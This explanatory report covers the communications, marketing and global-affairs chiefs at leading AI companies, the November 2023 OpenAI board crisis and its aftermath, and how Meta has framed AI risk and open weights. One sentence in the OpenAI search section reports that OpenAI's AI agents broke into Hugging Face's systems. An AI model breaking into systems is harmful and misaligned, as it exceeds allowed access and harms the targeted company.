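# Communications and marketing chiefs at the leading AI companies and how they present AI risk

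## Who runs communications and marketing at the leading AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta build most of the best-known AI models outside China. All five also talk publicly about the harm such models might do, such as helping someone break into a computer network, putting people out of work or, in the worst case several of their leaders have described, escaping human control. A company's safety messaging is what it tells the public about these dangers and its efforts to limit them. Chief executives deliver much of it, and most of the rest comes from company blog posts and spokespeople. The executives who run communications and marketing seldom speak on the record about AI risk. They influence the messaging through who answers a reporter, what goes into a statement and when it comes out, so it matters who held these jobs, when, and whom they reported to.

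### What the jobs are

A chief communications officer (CCO) runs a company's press relations, internal communications and public statements, while a chief marketing officer (CMO) runs its advertising and brand. A global affairs or corporate affairs chief handles government relations, communications or both, depending on the company.

The boundaries between these jobs are loose. When OpenAI appointed its first CCO in August 2024, Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024) reported that the role included media relations, internal communications, strategic messaging, events, brand design, social media, community and talent partnerships. Some of these would belong to marketing at other companies. In a rare remark by a communications executive on how frightening AI should sound, Lindsey Held, then OpenAI's head of public relations, told Axios that the technology is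 "less futuristic and scary if you understand the tangible value", and described the team's work as teaching people to use the tools.

Global affairs is closer to lobbying. Anthropic defines its chief global affairs officer's work as policy, international engagement and government relations, and does not mention the press. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI was adding policy staff as bipartisan efforts to regulate AI picked up across the United States.

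Whom a chief communications officer (CCO) reports to matters because it affects how early they hear about a model release or a security incident. An executive who hears while the leadership is still deciding what to do can argue for a delay or a fuller disclosure, rather than only choosing the wording afterwards. *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge* (Umoh, 2026) makes a similar point about access and influence, and quotes Bill Margaritis, who ran communications at FedEx for 15 years and calls the CCO an "early warning system for the enterprise", though his career gives him a stake in that view. Paul Argenti, who teaches corporate communications at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, is less emphatic about the role. He told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's search for a chief communications officer hits 9 months*, that OpenAI could certainly operate without a CCO, but he worried that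 repeated controversy might lead investors to see more risk in the company and pay less for its shares when it goes public.

A reporting line is only weak evidence of influence, because a chief executive can ignore a direct subordinate and listen to someone three levels down. But it is one of the few things companies disclose about these jobs, and at OpenAI it changed at least twice in a year.

The table gives the office holders. A dash means that the superior is unclear.

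| Company | Office | Holder | Dates | Previous job | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CCO | Hannah Wong | August 2024 to January 2026 | Already ran OpenAI's communications; at Apple until 2021 | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| OpenAI | Interim head of communications | Lindsey Held Bolton | From Wong's exit; end date unclear | Vice president of communications, OpenAI | Kate Rouch, CMO |
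| OpenAI | Interim head of communications | Chris Lehane | In charge by November 2026; start date unclear | Held the post alongside global affairs | – |
| OpenAI | Chief corporate affairs officer | Jill Hazelbaker | Appointment announced November 2026; start due early December | President and chief corporate affairs officer, Uber | Greg Brockman, president |
| OpenAI | CMO | Kate Rouch | December 2024 to April 2026 | CMO, Coinbase | – |
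| OpenAI | Interim CMO | Gary Briggs | From April 2026 | Former CMO, Meta | – |
| OpenAI | Global affairs chief | Chris Lehane | Vice president of global policy from August 2024; chief global affairs officer by April 2026 | Former policy chief, Airbnb | – |
| Anthropic | CCO | Sasha de Marigny | From November 2025 | Head of communications and brand, Anthropic | Daniela Amodei, president |
| Anthropic | Chief global affairs officer | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Appointment announced 2026 | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | – |
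| Google DeepMind | CCO | No publicly announced holder | – | – | – |
| xAI | CCO | No publicly announced holder | – | – | – |
| Meta | Global affairs chief | Nick Clegg | 2018 to January 2025 | Former British deputy prime minister | – |
| Meta | Global affairs chief | Joel Kaplan | From January 2025 | Vice president of global public policy, Meta | – |

### OpenAI: from Wong to Hazelbaker

Hannah Wong joined OpenAI from Apple in 2021 and built its communications team from almost nothing. According to Axios, the team grew from eight people when ChatGPT launched in late 2022 to more than 50 across the United States, Europe and Asia by August 2024. Wong was already running it in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within five days. The title of chief communications officer raised the rank of a job Wong already had, and she continued to report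 to Altman.

Hannah Wong's departure from OpenAI became public in December 2025. Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* gave her last day as the end of January 2026, which probably explains why some later accounts date her exit to December and others to January. In a LinkedIn post, she presented leaving after nearly five years as her own decision.

Accounts differ on who ran the team next. Axios named Lindsey Held Bolton, the Lindsey Held of the 2024 interview and by then vice president of communications, as interim lead reporting to the CMO, Kate Rouch. Eleven months later Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, wrote that Chris Lehane had led the team since Wong left, which taken literally means Bolton never did. The most likely explanation is that Axios reported the plan as it stood before Wong left, and Lehane took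 over later. A handover around April 2026 would make sense, because Rouch, the superior Axios had named for Bolton, stepped down then. Bolton may also have kept running the team day to day under Lehane. No source dates the change, and only the order is reasonably firm, with Bolton first and Lehane in charge by November.

Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024) described Lehane as a former Airbnb policy chief and a veteran of the Clinton White House. By April 2026, Fortune (2026) gave his title as chief global affairs officer. So for at least part of 2026, Lehane was responsible for OpenAI's dealings with lawmakers and also ran its press office.

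#### The search

OpenAI planned a formal search for Wong's successor, and TechRadar's *OpenAI's communication chief steps down* reported that Rouch would lead the search. Rouch's role in it ended by April, when Rouch left the company's marketing post for health reasons.

In the spring OpenAI offered the job to its first choice, Jill Hazelbaker of Uber, and she refused. Neither side gave a reason. An anonymous acquaintance of Hazelbaker's who had talked to OpenAI about the position speculated to Forlini that she may have refused because of her good relationship with Uber chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi, her high pay, and her unwillingness to move her family from Washington. Hazelbaker declined to comment.

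The Information reported that OpenAI had also talked to Sarah O'Brien, who runs communications for the former Apple designer Jony Ive, and to Aaron Zamost, formerly of the payments company Square. Some candidates told OpenAI's representatives that the job was inherently hard because Altman and other executives have wide freedom to speak in public. Altman makes many appearances and seems to set his own agenda. The claim is second-hand, from people who had spoken to the candidates, and the candidates were outsiders who had never done the job. It is still plausible, and it bears more directly on safety messaging than the previous concern, because a communications chief who cannot influence what the chief executive says about AI risk controls only the less noticed part of the company's message.

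By summer OpenAI's own recruiters had made little progress, and the company brought in an executive search firm, Daversa Partners. Three sources told Forlini that few eligible people were both willing and able to take such an exposed post. The year's events probably made recruiting harder. OpenAI had a disputed contract with the Pentagon, a court fight with Elon Musk and a trade-secrets lawsuit from Apple, and in July its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

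OpenAI also had not decided how senior the post should be. According to Umoh, one option was for the new chief to report to Greg Brockman, the company's co-founder and president. The other was to report to the CMO, a post with no permanent holder, which would have been a clear demotion from Wong's place beside Altman. Candidates also could not easily tell who else would be in the leadership when they arrived. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Altman's deputy Fidji Simo, the former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer among those who left within about a month that summer, while Brockman took a larger role in running the company.

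In July, before it had a new communications chief, OpenAI filled part of the job separately by hiring Josh King as a vice president of communications. His role is to run financial communications ahead of an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. King reports to the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and the public relations firm Brunswick Group supports him.

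#### The new post

On 3 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Hazelbaker would join after all, as chief corporate affairs officer, reporting to Brockman. The company told Forlini that she will stay on the East Coast and spend time in San Francisco. That removes one of the obstacles the anonymous source had guessed at, and having her report to Brockman rather than the CMO settles the argument about rank. Nothing public suggests that Altman accepted any limits on what he can say.

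An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the role is new and goes beyond that of a typical communications chief (Constantin, 2026, *'Most profound shift of our lifetime'*). It covers communications, reputation, the corporate brand, social media, partnerships and work to build public trust. The role looks less new than the spokesperson made it sound, because Wong's 2024 remit also included social media, partnerships and part of the brand. The clearer changes are a grander title, explicit responsibility for trust, and a reporting line to the president, Brockman, instead of the chief executive. Whether the new reporting line reduces the office's influence depends on how much of the company Brockman runs, and Axios reported that his share was growing.

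Hazelbaker joined Uber in 2015 after jobs at Google and Snap, and led policy and communications there under its co-founder Travis Kalanick. She became president in May 2026 and took on human resources and real estate as well. The description of her job at OpenAI does not mention government relations, and Lehane still leads global affairs. Her start date was early December 2026, so on 5 December she had just begun or was about to.

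#### Marketing

Kate Rouch, previously of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, became OpenAI's first CMO in December 2024. When she stepped down in April 2026, former Meta CMO Gary Briggs became interim CMO, a role he had also filled during an earlier leave. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* reported that Briggs would also recruit a permanent successor. In late September, Umoh described the position as vacant since April, and no appointment has been made public since.

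In 2026, OpenAI hired Colin Fleming from the software company ServiceNow. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, gives his title as CMO for business. His job is to sell OpenAI's products to companies, and it does not replace Rouch's, despite the similar title.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has had far less turnover. Sasha de Marigny was its first communications hire and has led the function ever since, first as head of communications and brand and from November 2025 as the company's first CCO. She previously ran brand communications at the investment firm Thrive Capital and at the payments company Stripe, where she helped build its book publisher, Stripe Press. She oversees communications, editorial and brand, according to Axios' *Scoop* on her promotion, and reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive,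 Dario Amodei. Once Hazelbaker reports to Brockman, the communications chiefs of both companies will answer to a co-founder who is president.

Anthropic's communications team grew from about 20 people in May 2025 to about 80 by November. In May, de Marigny told Axios' *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team* that she meant to triple the team by the end of the year. Axios later called the growth a tripling, although it was a quadrupling, so its two reports may have counted the team differently. OpenAI's last published figure, "more than 50" in August 2024, is too old for a fair comparison.

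De Marigny wanted subject experts as well as press officers. She invited biologists who like to communicate to get in touch, and said she needed people who could spot an oversimplified explanation. In May 2025 the team also covered policy and research communications, so it has at least a formal role in how Anthropic describes its safety work. Outsiders can't tell how much of any given text is de Marigny's own.

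In 2026 Anthropic put government relations under a separate executive, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. He is a former justice of the Supreme Court of California and had just stepped down as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institution. He had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since January and gave up that seat to take the job. Anthropic therefore has one person for the press and another for governments, which OpenAI did not have for part of the same year.

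### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI appears to have announced a chief communications officer, and it is unclear who heads communications at either in December 2026. The reasons probably differ. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which has its own communications, marketing and government affairs departments, so a statement about one of its models may come from the laboratory or from the parent company. At xAI, the founder, Elon Musk, makes many of the company's public statements himself on X, his social network, and its statements on risk often carry his name.

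Meta's senior post in this area is in global affairs. Nick Clegg, a Liberal Democrat and former British deputy prime minister, joined the company in 2018 to run global affairs and communications. His deputy, Joel Kaplan, replaced him in January 2025, in the weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration. Kaplan, a Republican, was a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House before joining Meta, and had handled the company's relations with Washington for more than a decade.

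## OpenAI from the November 2023 board crisis to the safety departures of 2024

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. In the five days before he returned, directors, managers and employees issued conflicting statements. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a profit-making business went to trial in spring 2026, and texts and testimony from it make it possible to check several of those statements.

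### Five days of statements

Four directors decided to remove Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three were outsiders, namely Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. They wrote in a notice on the company's website (OpenAI, 2023) that a review had led them to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and expected a "seamless transition". Greg Brockman, who lost the chairmanship but was meant to stay on as an employee, soon announced that he was quitting.

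On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, sent staff a memo, which Axios published in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says*. Lightcap wrote that, after several conversations with the board, managers could "say definitively" that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Once Axios published the internal memo, the public had a longer explanation from Altman's colleagues than from the board that had fired him.

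In a second statement on Sunday, the directors called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and wrote that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Again they gave no example. They also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Their private position may have been less firm than the statement. In a text to Murati that night, Altman asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" and said D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on an arrangement.

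By Monday the employees had a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to a new subsidiary of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Murati was the first to sign, and more than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, eventually did. They complained that the directors had never put any evidence for their allegations in writing, and that replacing Murati was against the company's interests.

Both complaints look odd coming from Murati, given her own part in the events, though the other signatories probably did not know about it. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo to the outside directors, which argued for firing Altman, had come from Murati. Early on Monday, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. As for Murati's replacement, Toner testified that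 Murati had not wanted to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision.

Altman also knew about the letter before the directors received it. In one of the 78 texts he and Murati exchanged over 14 hours, he asked her whether it was time to send it. That is evidence that he coordinated with Murati, the first signatory, but it does not show that he organised the letter or that employees signed for his reasons. By Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

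### What the dispute had to do with safety

Lightcap's exclusion of safety has fared worst against the later evidence, although it is not simply false.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model through the safety board's review.

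Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported further cases in 2025, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #12*. Altman told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the required approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that McCauley learned of the test when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach".

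Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Sutskever put the episode with the legal department in his memo without asking Kwon about it, and he testified that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Murati's testimony partly makes up for this because she spoke to both men. But she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and told the court that the firing had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Nobody has shown that an unsafe product caused the dismissal. Mowshowitz, who thinks the directors were right to fire Altman, goes further and says that Altman's allies spread a false story of a revolt by people worried about AI risk.

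So Lightcap was probably right that no safety practice triggered the firing, and he may only have been repeating what the directors told him. But employees who read that the decision had nothing to do with "anything related to" safety would not have guessed that the alleged dishonesty included misstatements about safety reviews.

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman against Musk, who plans to appeal. The jury was deciding a claim about OpenAI's change of purpose, so the trial did not settle whether Altman misled the board. When The Verge asked Altman why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for them.

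### The campaign from Altman's house

Altman cooperated at first. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times account that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that he asked the directors "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief. He changed his mind within hours.

The fullest description of what followed is in Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He told Farrow and Marantz that his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. In one tense call, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he doesn't recall it.

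Altman texted Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, minutes after the announcement, according to NDTV. NDTV also lists Shear, the board's own interim chief executive, among those who helped Altman return. Fortune (2025) reported that in a blog post a year later, Altman thanked Chesky and the investor Ron Conway and said they had stopped him from making several mistakes.

Lehane's part is less well documented. In March 2024 The Information reported that he had been advising Altman for more than a year and had handled the ouster for him. Kachwala (2024) relayed the report for Reuters in *Political veteran Chris Lehane nearing deal to join OpeanAI, The Information reports*. Reuters could not reach Lehane and had no immediate reply from OpenAI. Lehane was then chief strategy officer at a cryptocurrency investment firm, so on this account he was working for Altman personally, against the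 board that legally controlled OpenAI. He described the relationship more modestly in *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election* (Albergotti, 2024), saying that he had "offered some thoughts from the peanut gallery" after ChatGPT's launch and that things had progressed from there. He did not bring up the crisis. No public account identifies the statements he drafted or the reporters he called, so there is no good basis for crediting him with any particular message.

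Even less is public about Wong, who was running OpenAI's communications at the time. Press accounts call her instrumental in getting OpenAI through the crisis, but they don't say what she did. When she left, Axios credited her with guiding the company through "controversies", and Altman praised her ability to "bring clarity to complex ideas". Neither remark connects her to a statement from November 2023. Her position must have been awkward, because the directors who had authority over the company had just fired her boss, and the interim chief they chose was soon helping him return. The conflict outlasted the five days. During the new board's review of the firing, the technology journalist Eric Newcomer asked why OpenAI's communications staff were giving such pro-Altman statements, when their job was to represent the company and the board was supposed to be in charge.

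### Why the board lost

The directors explained themselves badly, which is commonly given as the reason they lost. In Hagey's account, they stayed quiet largely to protect Murati as a source, but they also didn't tell Murati why they had fired Altman when they asked her to take over. They were counting on her to calm the staff. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever admitted that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he blamed the board's inexperience for a rushed process.

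A rival explanation is that money and Microsoft decided the outcome. Before the firing, OpenAI employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer, an arranged sale that lets staff of a private company sell stock they cannot otherwise trade. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that Altman returned and the sale was back on track within days. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone meant employees could threaten to resign without risking their salaries. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported that by Saturday investors were considering using lawsuits and control over computing power as further pressure. Toner later said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once (Fortune, 2023).

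Murati is a partial test of the two views. She knew more of the case against Altman than any other employee and still signed the letter first, so a fuller explanation did not win over the one person known to have heard it. The test is weak because most of her colleagues had already taken a side by the time she signed, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to a list of examples on Friday afternoon.

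Rosie Campbell's testimony suggests that money was not the only reason employees signed the letter. Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She saw the job offer as a threat and Altman's return as the way to avoid it. More detail about his honesty might not have changed her reasoning.

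Pressure from staff and Microsoft seems to explain the board's surrender better than its poor communication does. The directors had reportedly told Murati on Sunday night that they did not care if everyone quit, and Toner had argued that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. By Monday Sutskever had signed the employees' letter, which left three directors facing a mass resignation. The board's silence probably mattered earlier, because for two days Altman's supporters gave the only detailed account, which helped unite the staff behind him. A divided staff would have been a much less convincing threat.

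### The WilmerHale review

The new board's chair, Bret Taylor, and the economist Larry Summers oversaw an inquiry into Altman's firing. Taylor said they had picked the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, in a December update to the company's announcement of Altman's return (OpenAI, 2023).

OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", according to The Japan Times (2024), and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm also found that the directors had acted too fast, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" in firing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

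That finding is compatible with Altman having misled the directors, because a board may fire a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. OpenAI reappointed him to the board the same day and did not publish a full report. Current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that the lack of disclosure shocked them. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said the doubts might require another investigation. Mowshowitz calls the review "mostly fake", a stronger claim than his evidence supports. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence and could not judge the investigation himself.

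Toner and McCauley did not accept the outcome, responding that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable in someone building AGI. In May, in her first long interview about the crisis, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). She made much the same case under oath two years later. Altman made a more general concession in January 2025, calling the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

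### Leike's resignation

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how humans could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company warned that failure might lead to human extinction, and pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left politely, but Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman replied there that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team.

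Altman's reply conceded the general point but did not address the pledge. Later reporting suggests that OpenAI fell far short of keeping it. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received between one and two per cent of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which would make the pledge useful to the company even if it never delivered the computing power.

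### The exit agreements

Leike was unusual in criticising OpenAI openly after he left. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper explained in Vox why so few others had. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying that the company's exit paperwork forbade former employees to criticise it for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Those who refused to sign risked losing company equity they had already earned, which was worth millions of dollars for some, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

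Altman replied on X the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, adding that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He apologised for the provision and said he "did not know this was happening" and should have. The following week, Gizmodo contrasted this statement with a second batch of documents from Vox.

The documents bear on his claim in different ways:

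| Document | Who signed it | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers for the company holding employees' equity, 10 April 2023 | Altman | Broad power to take back former employees' equity or block its sale |
| Separation letter | Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Staff must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Lightcap | A ban on criticising OpenAI |

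Altman signed a document giving OpenAI these powers, as Business Insider also reported. He may not have read the clauses, since chief executives do sign long legal papers unread, or he may have meant that he didn't know staff were using the powers as a threat. His denial is therefore doubtful but not disproved.

That defence is weaker for Kwon. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me". But the separation letter with his name on it contained the threat in plain language, as the Vox passage that Hasnain quotes shows. By his own account, OpenAI had also known about the problem for weeks before Vox made it public.

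Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity has held up so far, but it was irrelevant to anyone who had kept quiet because the company might take theirs. Within days of the second Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the terms from its standard paperwork.

### The "right to warn" letter

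On 4 June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI after losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. The group asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels failed.

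An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The spokesperson also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a new safety committee of the board. OpenAI had already made concessions on non-disparagement. But the signatories had not asked for an internal hotline, and the reply did not address their request for protection when they took concerns outside the company.

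By the autumn the company's tone was more combative. In October 2024 Albergotti asked Lehane, by then head of global policy, about critics who said people were leaving because Altman was dishonest or did not care about safety. "If anything, the exodus has been in and not out," Lehane said. He said that in a year OpenAI had grown from about 700 people to almost 2,000, and from under a million weekly users to 250 million. The earlier user figure is too low by a factor of about a hundred, since OpenAI had announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023. Either Lehane misspoke or the transcript is wrong.

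The staff numbers are more plausible, but they don't settle the question, because a company can triple in size while its safety researchers leave. Campbell testified in 2026 that OpenAI had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams, and that about half of her team left the company rather than take another job there.

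## How Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI have described AI risk since 2023

OpenAI's managers and critics disagreed about whether the company was careful enough, but both accepted that very capable AI could be dangerous. In 2023 Meta told the public that such fears were premature. Google DeepMind shared the fears and treated the danger mostly as a research problem. At xAI, Elon Musk warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the press office sent reporters automated replies.

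### Meta: from "quite stupid" models to superintelligence

The day after Meta released its open-weight model Llama 2 in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, said that talk of AI threatening humanity had "run ahead of the technology" and that people exaggerated the dangers of open models (LBC, *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*, 2023). He also called the models "quite stupid" (Taylor, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*, 2023). By November he was comparing the alarm to past "moral panic" over video games and bicycles and warning against premature regulation (Hogg, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, 2023).

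Clegg argued that the models were too weak to be a threat, which could hold only until someone built stronger ones. He also argued that openness is good in itself. In a Financial Times article, which National Technology's *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’* summarises, he wrote that a few large corporations could not sustainably keep foundational technology to themselves, and he pointed to the record of open-source software. Meta repeated the case for openness in January in *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (2024), but accepted that some proprietary models should stay closed. It also admitted that openness served its own interests.

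Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the company's fullest account of AI risk in a July 2024 letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He separated accidental from deliberate harm and argued that openness reduces accidents because outsiders can inspect the system. He expected large institutions, running better AI on more computers, to counter deliberate misuse by individuals or small groups. He wanted people to judge a model by whether it helps a wrongdoer more than a search engine would. He thought hostile states would steal the weights of closed models anyway. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

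A year later his tone had changed. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which Zuckerberg signed on 30 July 2025, described AI beyond human ability as "now in sight". It predicted "novel safety concerns" and promised that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) read this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. The qualification was not entirely new, given what Meta had conceded in January 2024. The bigger change was in how Meta described AI's abilities. Two years after Clegg called the models "quite stupid", Meta was presenting them as forerunners of superintelligence.

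Less than two weeks before that statement, Meta had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. We can't infer from his objection to the rules how dangerous he thinks the models are. Releasing weights would not have exempted Meta from the Act's strictest duties, because the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

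#### What Meta releases now

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights to itself. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama and noted Zuckerberg's promise that open models would follow. They came in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Terms |
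|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open weights under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta would not say whether it would release the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed; Meta's most capable models |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Open weights under Meta's own licence |

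Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the terms for the small model, and the large one has more conditions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that many developers can use the large model free. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) says that products built on it must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a use policy, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence. Lambert thinks the model is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would make it older than the 1.3 model Meta already had and weaker than the Wonder models Meta had announced three days before.

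Meta now gives away a good model and sells access to its best ones. It has not said that it withholds those because they are dangerous. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published with the first Muse Spark, reported strong safeguards and found that the model lacked the autonomy to escape control, neither of which is a reason to withhold it. In August Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume" releasing some open models now that the new laboratory was up and running, which suggests that reorganisation caused the gap. Commercial motives are at least as likely. Meta offers Muse Wonder through a developer service, so the 2024 argument that selling access was not its business no longer applies.

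#### The balance of power

By summer 2026 Meta was also advertising its optimism. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes a campaign video against the idea that AI will "leave us behind", which includes the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers."

On 10 August, Zuckerberg signed Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter of about 6,500 words that sets out the argument behind the slogan. Unlike Clegg in 2023, he takes existential risk seriously and gives it its own section. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone because people disagree about what is good, so safety has to come from many systems with different owners keeping one another in check. He considers it most dangerous for a laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, however responsible its reasons sound. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, counted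 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and none of "advertising", which supplies most of Meta's revenue.

In three years Meta went from defending openness because AI was weak to defending it because AI would be overwhelmingly strong. Both positions favour Meta's strategy, which is a reason for some suspicion but doesn't refute either. The company also now uses the term more loosely. In 2024 openness meant weights that anyone could download and keep, but in the 2026 letter "distributing" superintelligence mostly means giving billions of people access to an agent that Meta runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to the public, so Zuckerberg's contrast with "most other labs" is weaker than he suggests.

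Zuckerberg's main example is that trials would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than today if everyone had one. The argument works for lawsuits because the two sides' strengths roughly cancel out. It may work for computer security, where attackers and the people who patch flaws can use the same tool to find them. It works badly for biological weapons, since a pathogen can spread much faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg partly concedes this. He asks for "additional humility" about biology, wants governments to control dangerous materials, and says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge.

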